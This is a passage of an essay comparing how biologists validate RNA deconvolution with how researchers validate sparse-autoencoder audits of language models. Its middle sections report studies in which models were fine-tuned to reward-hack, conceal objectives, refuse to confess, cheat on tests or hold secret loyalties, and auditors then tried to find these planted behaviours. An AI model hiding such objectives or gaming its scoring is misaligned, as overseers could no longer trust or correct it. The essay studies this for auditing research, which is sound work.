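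The spike-ins' share of reads can change between samples even when they work correctly. If they make up 2% of one sample, and a second sample contains half as much natural messenger RNA, their share rises to nearly 4%. *cdev*, a study of spike-in data from five species, found the same fluctuations and argues that they are normal in uncorrected counts and do not disqualify the spike-ins.

Risso and colleagues' comparison of two untreated groups of fish is harder to explain this way. Most genes should have been equally active in both groups, but the spike-ins shifted relative to the genes. Correcting the data to make the spike-ins equal would have made genes in general look more active in one group than in the other. An error in the amount of spike-in added could also have caused part of the shift. Risso and colleagues still got reasonable results with a more flexible correction, which uses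 the spike-ins to identify the disturbances but estimates each gene's response separately.

Later work found physical differences that could explain some of the mismatch. The ERCC controls have tails of about 24 adenines, much shorter than those of typical human messenger RNA. In *LAST-seq*, Lyu and Chen (2023) made controls with 60-adenine tails and found that their sequencing method captured these more efficiently. A laboratory that relied on the ERCC controls would therefore underestimate how well the method captures natural RNA. The controls also lack the chemical cap at the other end of natural messenger RNA, which some methods need to detect a molecule. *CapTrap-seq* describes a way to add the cap with two enzymes.

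A spike-in can thus be excellent for one purpose and misleading for another. Without a cap, these controls are useless for a method that captures molecules by their caps, but the missing cap doesn't affect capture by the tail.

### Adding cells to a mixture

ERCC controls test sequencing but not deconvolution, because no cell type contains them. To test deconvolution, researchers have to add cells or RNA from cells.

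In 2015, Newman and colleagues published CIBERSORT, a supervised method that estimates the proportions of 22 types of immune cell. They wanted it to work on tumours, where noise, closely related cell types and material missing from the reference all interfere. Cancer cells are the most important missing material, so an obvious test is to add them in increasing amounts to a mixture of immune cells.

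For example, suppose the immune cells in a sample are 50% T cells, 30% B cells and 20% monocytes. If a researcher adds cancer cells until they make up 80% of the sample, the three types fall to 10%, 6% and 4% of the whole, but their shares of the immune cells don't change. A method that reports those shares should therefore give the same estimates at every dose of cancer cells. If its estimate for T cells rises with the dose, it is attributing some of the cancer signal to T cells. The researcher doesn't need to know the original proportions to see this, so the test also works on real blood.

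Estimates can stay constant and still be wrong, so the test does not replace a direct count. Newman and colleagues also compared CIBERSORT's estimates with flow cytometry. To find the smallest amount of a cell type that a method can detect, researchers have to vary the amount of that type instead, as White and colleagues did with computer-made mixtures in the DREAM Challenge.

### Planting a behaviour in a language model

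The most literal counterpart for a neural network would be a spike-in of activations. Researchers could choose a new direction, add a known amount of it to a known share of a real model's activations, train an SAE on the result and check whether any latent has that direction. They would know the exact dose and still have a real background. But the network itself would not have produced the feature, and an arbitrary direction might be easier or harder to find than a natural one.

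Researchers who test audits usually plant a behaviour instead. They do this by fine-tuning a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. This gives an auditor a realistic task, because the model does behave in the planted way. However, the researchers know only what they trained the model on, not which features the training changed or by how much, so the planted behaviour lacks the known quantity that a spike-in has.

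In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how its answers are scored, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective, and three of them found it. This shows that an audit can succeed against a model trained to hide something, but the study tested only one spiked-in objective at one strength, and the same people cannot repeat the test once they know the answer.

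Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the test many times. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. These included flattering users, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and cheating on programming tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

- For transcript training, they used 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, along with 3,000 ordinary ones.
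- For document training, they used 40,000 invented documents that described the model as having the behaviour.

The models often confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues also trained them not to. They again used two methods, and the one that explicitly penalized confessions worked better. The combinations gave 56 models.

The auditor could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. After each attempt it submitted ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. This scoring is generous because wrong guesses are not penalised, and it does not measure how often the auditor would raise a false alarm about a harmless model.

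The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. All three used a second language model to write varied prompts, for example by having the audited model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation. None of them used the audited model's internals. Tools that did use internals helped with some models, but SAEs helped little with any type of model. A tool that pushed the activations toward honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they did not have.

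The SAE tool ran each model on 50 general questions and listed the 50 most active latents for each token, leaving out tokens whose latents had no common theme. It made the biggest difference for a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with the SAE tool, which had listed latents related to AI governance and criticism of government and so led the auditor to ask about those topics. Two of the prompting tools had 15 successes each. The SAE result may also be too high, because this was one of 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools.

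For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE listed latents for the format of programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. An audit can fail because the SAE lacks the right latent, because the tool doesn't display it or because the auditor doesn't understand it, and the success rate doesn't distinguish these causes. Nor does success prove that the decomposition is correct, since a latent that responds vaguely to politics could have been enough to point the auditor toward AI regulation.

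### Traces of narrow training

Sheshadri and colleagues found that, averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessions, but in 22.2% on transcript-trained models with the stronger training. If the way researchers plant a behaviour matters this much, a planted behaviour could also be much easier to find than one that develops by itself.

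Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found evidence of this in 33 fine-tuned test models, 20 of which they trained themselves. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad advice, some concealed a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats. Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. They subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens, and used the model itself to translate each average into words.

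These words often revealed the topic of the training. For a model trained on false claims about baking, they included "culinary", even though the web text was unrelated to food. Depending on the type of model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant. Adding the average difference to the model's activations also made it write text that resembled its training data.

An AI auditor with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An auditor that could only chat did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. The first auditor identified the subject for 82% of the models when it was not allowed to ask any questions.

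Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always expecting cakes. To test this, they restored the activations' original values along the direction of the average difference and left everything else unchanged. The fine-tuned models then became worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three models they tested became better at predicting ordinary text, which supports the explanation. In the third, resetting other directions also did damage, so the result was unclear.

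When Minder and colleagues compared models before and after broader training for general conversation, they found little or no readable trace of it. Three models trained to interpret particular kinds of image, such as pictures of food, showed only a faint trace. An auditor may therefore find much less evidence of a dangerous tendency that a model acquired during broad training than of one that was planted.

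This could also help explain why the SAE detected signs of AI regulation in a model answering general questions. If document training shifts all of a model's activations toward one subject, latents for that subject will be active even when it hasn't come up. Traces like these would make an audit look more sensitive than it is, whereas the short tails of the ERCC controls made methods look less sensitive than they were.

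### More natural planted behaviours

The simplest remedy is to make the training data less uniform. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and mixed in up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the AI auditors could no longer reliably identify the subject. Training also instilled the false facts less firmly, especially in the smallest Llama model, so the mixing weakened the spike-in itself as well as making it more natural. In models trained to give bad advice, mixing in ordinary conversations weakened the traces, but the auditor with access to them still did better than one that could only chat with the model.

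Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that researchers need to check more than these traces. ("Model organism" is a common name for a model with a planted behaviour.) A good test model should also keep the original model's general abilities and reason in a similar style. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured the planted behaviour, but only four had fully reported tests of general knowledge, and none had fully reported tests of conversation quality.

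Such damage can make a behaviour harder to find. Wang and colleagues studied 80 small models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' original creators had trained them to answer with a single word, and one gave no reasons even when asked to explain its decision. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another instead of copying a correct one. The logit lens, which translates activations into words, became better at revealing the rule in the models whose knowledge and conversation improved most. In another collection of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

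Fine-tuning can therefore make an audit too easy, by leaving an obvious trace, or too hard, by damaging what a tool reads. The size of this effect is also hard to predict. Wang and colleagues trained new models with medical biases, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients or diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis. A tool similar to the logit lens recovered more about the racial bias from models that had kept more medical knowledge, but less about the gender bias from models that had kept more conversational ability.

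They then had an AI auditor investigate 163 of these models, starting from ten examples of biased answers. SAE latents helped it identify the racial bias, as did the two other internal tools, but how much such tools helped depended on the bias. When the auditor could only chat with a model, its success closely followed how often the bias appeared in the model's written reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.79). An auditor could therefore have a high success rate on such models mainly because their written reasoning reveals the bias.

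Wang and colleagues and Minder and colleagues report different but compatible results on mixing other data into narrow training. Mixing helps when narrow training leaves a strong trace, but it adds a different trace if the extra text has a recognizable style. In all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, adding general conversations made the models' reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's, because the models picked up the style of the added text, such as bulleted lists. Their medical models had almost no readable traces for mixing to remove.

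### What would a dose series look like?

An ERCC experiment covers a millionfold range of doses, while most audits of planted behaviours use a single high dose. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all their models showed the planted behaviour more strongly than the original model did, and Wang and colleagues audited only models whose bias exceeded a threshold. Their results show how often an auditor finds a strong behaviour, but not the weakest behaviour it could find.

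Researchers could vary the dose by changing the number of training examples, the share of examples that contain the behaviour, or the strength of the change to the model's weights. Both groups have done part of this for other reasons. Minder and colleagues diluted their documents with ordinary text. They also trained models on fewer documents, which weakened both the traces and the false beliefs. They tracked how readable the traces were at each level. This is close to a dose-response experiment, but they did not use SAEs.

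Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the change directly. They averaged the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(fine-tuned)

At q = 1 the model has the full planted change, and at q = 0 it is the original model. Wang and colleagues wanted a model that kept the bias with less damage, and they succeeded. One model with an age bias gave the biased answer 72% of the time at q = 1 and at least as often at q = 0.8, but the rate fell below their threshold at q = 0.6 and lower. As q decreased over the same series, medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the original model's.

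The behaviour therefore did not weaken in proportion to the change in the weights. An auditor who only chats with the model would measure the same dose at q = 1 and q = 0.8, but one who compares its weights with the original model's would measure a dose one-fifth smaller at q = 0.8. A dose series should record both the size of the internal change and how often the behaviour occurs, because tools may differ in which one they respond to.

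It should also separate the effect of the dose from the effect of the behaviour, since flattery may be easy to find at any dose and a secret loyalty difficult. Biologists faced this problem with the ERCC controls, which differ in length and composition. Pine, Munro and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC) reference material*, used a modified Latin square, a design that rotates ingredients through different doses. Applied to four planted behaviours, a simple version would need four models:

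| Model | Flattery | Self-promotion | Secret loyalty | Invented citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Low | Medium | High |
| 2 | Low | Medium | High | None |
| 3 | Medium | High | None | Low |
| 4 | High | None | Low | Medium |

Every behaviour occurs once at every dose, and every model lacks one behaviour, so researchers could also see the auditor's false alarms. The design assumes that the behaviours don't affect each other, which researchers would have to check by planting some of them alone.

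The limit of detection would be the lowest dose at which the auditor reports the behaviour significantly more often than at a dose of zero. With 16 attempts per model, as in *AuditBench*, only a large difference would be significant. If the auditor wrongly reports the behaviour in one of 16 attempts on a model without it, the auditor would have to report it in at least six of 16 attempts on a model with the behaviour to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. Repeated attempts on one model are also weak evidence about other models with the same dose, so researchers would need to train several models at each dose.

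Even a complete series would give a detection limit only for behaviours planted by the same training method. The best tool in *AuditBench* succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents, but its advantage over plain chat largely disappeared on models trained on transcripts and given the stronger training against confessions. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the series with several training methods, and an auditor who finds nothing in a new model would have to judge which of the limits, if any, applies to it.

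## Can an independent measurement stand in for the truth?

A spike-in shows how a method responds to an ingredient that researchers added, but not whether the method was right about what the sample already contained. To check that, biologists measure the same sample in a different way, called an orthogonal assay. This assay has errors too. Agreement between the two methods is good evidence that both are close to the truth if their errors are unrelated, but methods that share the same errors can agree on a wrong answer.

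### What each assay counts

In flow cytometry, a laboratory attaches fluorescent antibodies to proteins on the cells and counts the cells as they pass a laser one at a time. This works well for blood because its cells are already separate. Newman and colleagues used it to check CIBERSORT.

Tissue staining also uses antibodies, but on a thin slice with the cells still in place. The result may be a count of stained cells or only the amount of stain. *Bulk brain tissue cell-type deconvolution with bias correction* compares deconvolution with staining in 69 matched brain samples, after rescaling the staining values to range from zero to one. Such a comparison can show whether the two methods agree on which samples contain more neurons, but not whether an estimate of 30% neurons is correct.

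In situ RNA imaging uses a microscope to detect RNA from chosen genes in a slice of tissue. Software then outlines each cell and assigns it a type based on the RNA detected in it. Single-cell sequencing measures RNA from thousands of genes in each cell, but only in cells that survive being separated from the tissue.

Deconvolution, by contrast, estimates shares of the RNA. Suppose a sample contains 50 cells of type A, with 2 units of RNA each, and 50 cells of type B, with 1 unit each. Type A supplies 100 of the 150 units. A cytometer should report 50/50 and a deconvolution method 67/33, and both would be right. In general, if type k makes up a share pₖ of the cells and each of its cells holds rₖ units of RNA, then

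RNA share of type k = rₖpₖ ÷ Σⱼ rⱼpⱼ

An analyst who knows the RNA content of each type can reverse the calculation by dividing each RNA share by rₖ and rescaling the results to add up to one. Correlation doesn't reliably show whether this correction is needed. In three samples with 10%, 50% and 90% type A, the RNA shares would be 18%, 67% and 95%. These correlate at 0.99 with the cell shares, even though the middle one is off by 17 percentage points.

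The same kind of error appears in real blood. *Complete deconvolution of cellular mixtures based on linearity of transcriptional signatures* compares an unsupervised method with flow cytometry in three data sets covering 205 donors. The method identified the cell types correctly, but it always overestimated lymphocytes and underestimated neutrophils, whichever technology measured the RNA. The paper suggests that differences in RNA per cell cause this bias. *CSsingle* reports a similar bias in 14 laboratory mixtures of two cell lines with very different RNA contents.

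### Are the errors independent?

In *Effective methods for bulk RNA-seq deconvolution using scnRNA-seq transcriptomes*, Avila Cobos, Najaf Panah and colleagues (2023) tested flow cytometry and single-cell sequencing on known mixtures. They combined six cell types in six different proportions and recorded how many cells of each type they put in. The correlation with these counts was 0.97 for flow cytometry and 0.96 for single-cell sequencing. The correlation between the two assays was lower, at 0.92.

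The correlation between the two assays is what independent errors should produce. If two measurements make unrelated errors, their correlation with each other is the product of their correlations with the truth, which here is 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.93. Avila Cobos and colleagues also conclude that the two assays introduce independent errors.

The same rule makes it possible to estimate accuracy without knowing the truth, given three measurements whose errors are all independent. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second measurements, and so on, then

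(correlation of measurement 1 with the truth)² = r₁₂r₁₃ ÷ r₂₃

Shared errors can make this estimate badly wrong. Suppose methods A and B each have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth but make such similar mistakes that their correlation with each other is 0.9. A third measurement, C, has independent errors and a correlation of 0.8 with the truth, so its correlation with A and with B is 0.48. The formula then estimates the correlation with the truth as 0.95 for A and B and 0.51 for C. The most accurate measurement gets the lowest estimate because the errors A and B share raise their correlation with each other.

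Single-cell sequencing is particularly likely to share errors with deconvolution, because it often supplies the reference profiles. It also loses fragile cells. Suppose a tissue contains equal numbers of sturdy and fragile cells, and 80% of the sturdy cells but only 20% of the fragile ones survive separation. The sequenced cells will then be 80% sturdy and 20% fragile. Bulk RNA extraction doesn't need intact cells, so the bulk sample still contains both types equally. A benchmark that takes the sequenced proportions as the truth would score a correct 50/50 estimate as wrong and give a better score to a method that copied the proportions in the reference.

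How cells are stored can also affect the comparison. Avila Cobos and colleagues compared two deconvolution methods with single-cell measurements of mouse kidney. Both methods agreed well with the measurements when the separated cells had been fresh or preserved in methanol, but poorly when they had been frozen. A researcher who had only the frozen cells could have blamed the algorithms for the poor agreement.

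Fluid samples avoid some of these problems. *Estimation of immune cell content in tumour tissue using single-cell RNA-seq data* reports good overall agreement between flow cytometry, single-cell sequencing and deconvolution in fluid from three patients with ovarian cancer. But three samples are too few to measure any method's accuracy.

### Four assays on one piece of brain

Huuki-Myers, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark of cellular deconvolution methods using a multi-assay dataset*, made a similar comparison in solid tissue. They took 19 blocks of prefrontal cortex from ten deceased donors and cut adjacent slices for different assays. For bulk sequencing, they extracted RNA from whole cells, from nuclei and from the material around the nuclei, and prepared each extract in two ways, which gave 110 usable samples. As the reference, they used 56,000 single nuclei they had already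 sequenced from the same blocks. They counted six broad cell types by combining RNA imaging with antibody staining. Each slice could show only three types, so they needed two sets of slices. Only 60% of the images passed their quality checks.

They ran six supervised methods and compared the estimates with the imaging:

| Method | Correlation with imaging | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
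| Bisque | 0.54 | 14 |
| hspe | 0.53 | 14 |
| CIBERSORTx | 0.49 | 15 |
| MuSiC | 0.05 | 20 |
| BayesPrism | 0.01 | 16 |
| DWLS | 0.00 | 23 |

These scores are low compared with those from laboratory mixtures, and even the best may overstate how accurate the methods are. The correlations pool all the cell types, so part of a method's score can come from the fact that excitatory neurons are common and microglia are rare, which an analyst could predict without looking at the sample.

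Bisque seems to have depended on this kind of prior information. When Huuki-Myers and colleagues cut the reference down to equal numbers of nuclei from each cell type, the average of Bisque's estimates over 1,000 random selections had no correlation with the imaging (−0.02), while hspe's still had a correlation of 0.47. With a reference from only three other donors, Bisque's correlation fell to 0.18.

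The reference proportions were themselves doubtful. Imaging and sequencing of nuclei agreed well on inhibitory neurons, with a correlation of 0.81, but for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, the correlation was −0.41. Sequencing gave lower proportions of astrocytes and higher proportions of oligodendrocytes than imaging did, and most deconvolution methods erred in the same directions. Bisque's estimates had a correlation of 0.74 with the sequencing proportions and 0.54 with the imaging proportions. A benchmark that used only sequencing would have given Bisque the higher score and hidden the errors Bisque shared with sequencing.

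Imaging can also be wrong. Astrocytes have complicated shapes that are hard for software to outline, and every method scored better when Huuki-Myers and colleagues left astrocytes out. With only two assays, we can't tell which one miscounted them. The median shares of the six cell types in the images also add up to 62%, whereas deconvolution estimates must add up to 100%, so even a perfect method would have shown some error.

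RNA content explains part of the disagreement. When Huuki-Myers and colleagues gave MuSiC the average size of each cell type's nucleus as a stand-in for RNA content, the correlation between MuSiC's estimates and the imaging proportions rose from 0.05 to 0.36. They had measured the sizes in the same images as the proportions, so this comparison is a little less independent than the others.

The choice of standard may also have changed which method looked best. DWLS came last here, but Avila Cobos and colleagues found it the most accurate method on six of seven tissue data sets. They relied mainly on sequenced cells or nuclei for the true proportions. The tissues and gene selection also differed, so the standard is only one possible reason for the different rankings.

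More recent results in tumours are somewhat better. In *Benchmarking cell-type deconvolution in cross-platform transcriptomic data*, Singh, Cakmak and colleagues (2026) compared estimates from seven methods with stained B and T cells in 28 matched regions, and the best correlation was 0.71. When they measured RNA from the same tissue blocks with a second technology, the estimated proportions of these cells changed substantially.

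### What would be independent for a neural network?

Researchers can read a network's activations exactly, so they don't need another instrument to check the numbers. They are uncertain about what the numbers represent. Evidence on this can come from labelled texts, from descriptions of the latents or from the model's behaviour, and each shares something different with the SAE:

| Check | What it shares with the SAE | What it can miss |
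|---|---|---|
| A description tested on the latent's strongest examples | The latent's activity and the choice of examples | Weaker activations with another meaning |
| New texts resembling the latent's examples | The choice of examples | Parts of a concept that none of the examples contain |
| A probe trained on labelled texts | The activations | Mistakes in the labels, and whether the network uses the concept |
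| The model's behaviour | Neither the activations nor the latents | Properties that do not show in behaviour |

These checks can give different results even when all of them are correct, as cell counts and RNA shares can. A probe might correctly detect that a model's activations mark a statement as false, while the model repeats the statement because no later layer uses that information.

### Probes on labelled concepts

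Probes depend on human labels but not on the SAE's latents. If a probe and a latent respond to the same texts, two partly independent methods have found the same concept. Both methods still use the same activations, so both will fail if the network does not represent the concept at that layer.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 sets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and SAE probes on only the 16 or 128 latents whose activity differed most between the two classes. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

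They then tested whether a practitioner would benefit from having SAE probes as an extra option. For each data set, they picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 data sets, and adding the option slightly lowered average performance. It also brought no overall gain when examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

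The baseline made a large difference to this comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes use all the tokens in a text instead of only the last one, the share of data sets on which SAE probes beat ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens.

These results are stronger evidence about the decomposition's usefulness than about its correctness. An ordinary probe can combine all the numbers in an activation to fit the labels, so even the true features might not outperform it, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the individual latents they examined provide better evidence about whether the decomposition is correct.

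One latent identified the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. Translating the texts into French lowered the AUC to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. An auditor who relied on such a latent to detect a dangerous request could miss the same request in another language.

In other cases the labels were wrong. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of only 0.76 on a standard grammar data set, but many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences whose labels the majority rejected, the latent did better than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels. The vote is not a perfect standard either, since human speakers in an earlier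 study disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

Labels can also make a latent look better than it is. Another latent distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation, and the AI texts in that data set more often ended with a full stop. Independent labels are therefore most useful when researchers examine the cases where the label and the latent disagree, and at least some where they agree, instead of just recording the score.

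### A supervised dictionary as a yardstick

A single probe tests one concept. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) compares SAEs with a whole dictionary built from labels. It uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had worked out how the model does this, and therefore which attributes matter: the repeated name, the other name and the order in which the names first appear.

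They calculated a direction for each value of each attribute by subtracting averages. For example,

u(Mary) = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all sentences

To change the answer from Mary to John, the researchers subtracted u(Mary) from an activation and added u(John). They then checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it did with the activation from a real sentence with John in place of Mary. The supervised dictionary did well enough on this test to show what a good decomposition could achieve.

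For SAEs, Makelov and colleagues allowed each edit to change at most two latents, which did not have to match the labelled attributes. This makes the test fairer to an SAE that divides the information differently from the labels. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by replacing the whole activation.

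The original SAE design did much worse than the supervised dictionary, while two newer designs, TopK and gated SAEs, came close to it. However, these SAEs were trained on activations from the same kind of sentence. SAEs of the original design did even worse when trained on general text, which is what an auditor would normally have.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, made a similar comparison on simple sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". For each word in each position, they measured how often the best-matching unit was more active when the word was present than when it was absent (chance is 50%). TopK SAEs scored between 73% and 98% on six models, while SAEs trained with the labels scored between 97% and almost 100%. The largest gap was on ModernBERT, where the TopK SAE scored 73% and the SAE trained with labels scored 99.99%,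 even though the TopK SAE had the better reconstruction, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 97%.

### Descriptions written from examples

The descriptions that language models write for latents offer another check. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that researchers usually score a description by having a language model predict the latent's activity from it, then correlating the prediction with the latent's real activity.

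This test's independence depends on the choice of texts. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), a language model produces both the description and the score from the texts that activate a latent most strongly. Suppose a latent is strongly active on 100 texts about making weapons and weakly active on 900 about ordinary chemistry. The ten strongest examples will all be about weapons, so the description will be too. The description will look perfect when tested on other strong examples, but it covers only a tenth of the texts that activate the latent.

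Newer procedures remove some of this bias. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each of four levels of activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes further by using different articles for writing and testing the descriptions, and by having two language models test each other's descriptions so that neither can favour its own. Both models could still miss the same errors.

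The score also depends on the choice of inactive texts. Suppose a latent responds only to aspirin, but its description is "medicine". If 2% of randomly chosen texts are about medicine, a test with 50 active texts and 50 random inactive ones would produce about one mistake, for an accuracy of 99%. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls this a bias towards recall, which allows broad descriptions to score well even when they are inaccurate. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds inactive texts on which a latent with a similar direction is active. A text about ibuprofen, for example, would show that "medicine" is too broad.

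A latent can be good even when its description is bad. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE latent that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

### Does the latent respond to everything it should?

Even a correct description of the texts that activate a latent does not show which similar texts fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such failures without using descriptions, so that a bad description could not be mistaken for a bad latent. They gave a language model 15 texts that had activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

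Most latents did well on the test in an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma-2-2b, but sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the usual description score. Of 1,347 latents with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth.

Some latents might have failed to activate because the language model wrote unsuitable texts, so Tian and colleagues had people compare the texts with the original examples without knowing where they came from. The judges rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. Most of the failures were therefore due to the latents rather than the texts.

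Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs became larger, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The same trend held among smaller SAEs of seven designs, even Matryoshka.

The test probably gives too favourable a picture for an audit. About 79% of the latents in the largest SAE were too rare to test or depended on more context than the short examples contained. A latent for a dangerous but unusual behaviour could easily be among them.

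The new texts also resemble examples that were chosen because they activated the latent. The "living room" latent would probably pass, because its examples would all be in English and a language model would imitate them in the same language. Kantamneni and colleagues found this latent's limitation because they chose the French texts without regard to what activated it.

### Behaviour as a check

The model's behaviour can provide a standard that depends on neither the activations nor the SAE. For example, to test a latent thought to represent false statements, researchers could check the model's answers against an encyclopaedia and see whether the latent was more active when the answers were false. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses behaviour differently, by scoring whether a latent's description matches the latent's influence on what the model writes. A separate score tests whether texts that fit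 the description activate the latent.

This independence is easy to lose. If the same language model describes the latents and judges the behaviour, the same errors can affect both. For example, if it treats polite disagreement as hostile, it could describe a latent for disagreement as "hostility" and then confirm the description by judging the studied model's disagreements to be hostile.

A more basic difficulty is that the most independent check, the model's behaviour, is often unavailable for the properties that worry auditors most. Auditors want to inspect a model's internals partly because its behaviour may not reveal everything. If a model behaves well during testing, there are no examples of bad behaviour against which to check a latent thought to represent hidden intentions.

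### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Labelled concepts cover only what people thought to label, so a latent that matches no label may still represent something real, as with the board-game models. Makelov and colleagues call their choice of attributes a central limitation, even though research on how the model performs the task supported that choice. Biologists have the same problem. The brain images could show only six broad cell types, so a method would not have scored higher on that benchmark for correctly separating two kinds of excitatory neuron.

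This is a good reason not to count unmatched latents as errors, but a weaker reason to ignore labelled concepts that an SAE misses. Suppose an auditor tests 50 concepts and finds no suitable latent for ten of them. If those 50 were a random sample of all the concepts the network represents, the SAE would probably be missing about 10% to 33% of them. But people tend to label concepts that are common and easy to name, and SAEs learn common features more easily than rare ones, so the SAE is probably missing a larger share of the unlabelled concepts.

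If an auditor can label examples of a dangerous property, an ordinary probe may detect it without any decomposition. An SAE could add the most where no labels exist, but its performance on labelled concepts is only indirect evidence that it would succeed there.

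## Is agreement between runs and methods evidence of correctness?

To test a component for agreement, researchers run the algorithm again from a different random start, or run another algorithm, and see whether the same component appears. They can do this even if nobody has labelled the component. A component that appears only once may be an accident of that run. Even a component that appears every time may reflect something the runs share other than the data itself, such as the algorithm or the way researchers prepared the data.

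### Repeating NMF from random starts

Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004), in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*, turned NMF's random starts into a test. They wanted to group tumour samples by type and to find out how many groups the data support. For each candidate number of components, their procedure has five steps:

1. Run NMF from a random start and assign each sample to the component that has the largest amount in it.
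2. Record the grouping in a connectivity matrix, with a 1 for each pair of samples in the same group and a 0 for each pair in different groups.
3. Repeat this from new random starts, typically 20 to 100 times, and average the matrices. Each entry of the resulting consensus matrix is the share of runs that put two samples together.
4. Build a tree that joins the samples that most often appear together first.
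5. Calculate the cophenetic correlation, which measures how well the tree matches the consensus matrix.

The last step compares two distances for each pair of samples. One is 1 minus their entry in the consensus matrix, and the other is the height at which the tree joins them. The cophenetic correlation is the ordinary correlation between these distances over all pairs. If every run gives the same grouping, all the distances are 0 or 1, the tree reproduces them exactly, and the correlation is 1.

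Suppose samples A and B are together in 80% of runs, A and C in 60%, and B and C in 40%. The distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The tree joins A and B at 0.2 and adds C at 0.5, the average of its distances from the other two. The tree distances are therefore 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the cophenetic correlation is 0.87.

Brunet and colleagues choose a number of components at which the cophenetic correlation begins to fall. They also inspect the consensus matrix, which is wise because the correlation can be perfect even when the runs often disagree. For example, if samples A and B cluster together in 70% of runs and C clusters with each of them in 50%, the hierarchical clustering tree fits the distances exactly, so the correlation is 1.

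Brunet and colleagues applied the procedure to the 38 leukaemia samples that Devarajan later used. With two components, all 50 runs gave the same grouping. One group contained 25 of the 27 samples of acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (ALL), and the other contained the remaining two and all 11 samples of acute myelogenous leukaemia (AML). With three components, NMF also separated the B-cell and T-cell forms of ALL, with two samples misplaced. Four components gave another stable grouping, but they could not say what the extra group meant. Agreement dropped with five components. Gaujoux and Seoighe repeated the analysis and found the same pattern.

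Brunet and colleagues also tested the self-organizing map, another clustering method that starts at random. With two groups, about 70% of runs separated AML from ALL, while the others put AML together with T-cell ALL. Both groupings follow real biological differences. The method had to merge two of the three leukaemia types to make two groups, and which two it merged depended on the random start. Runs can therefore disagree even when each finds real structure.

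### Errors that every run repeats

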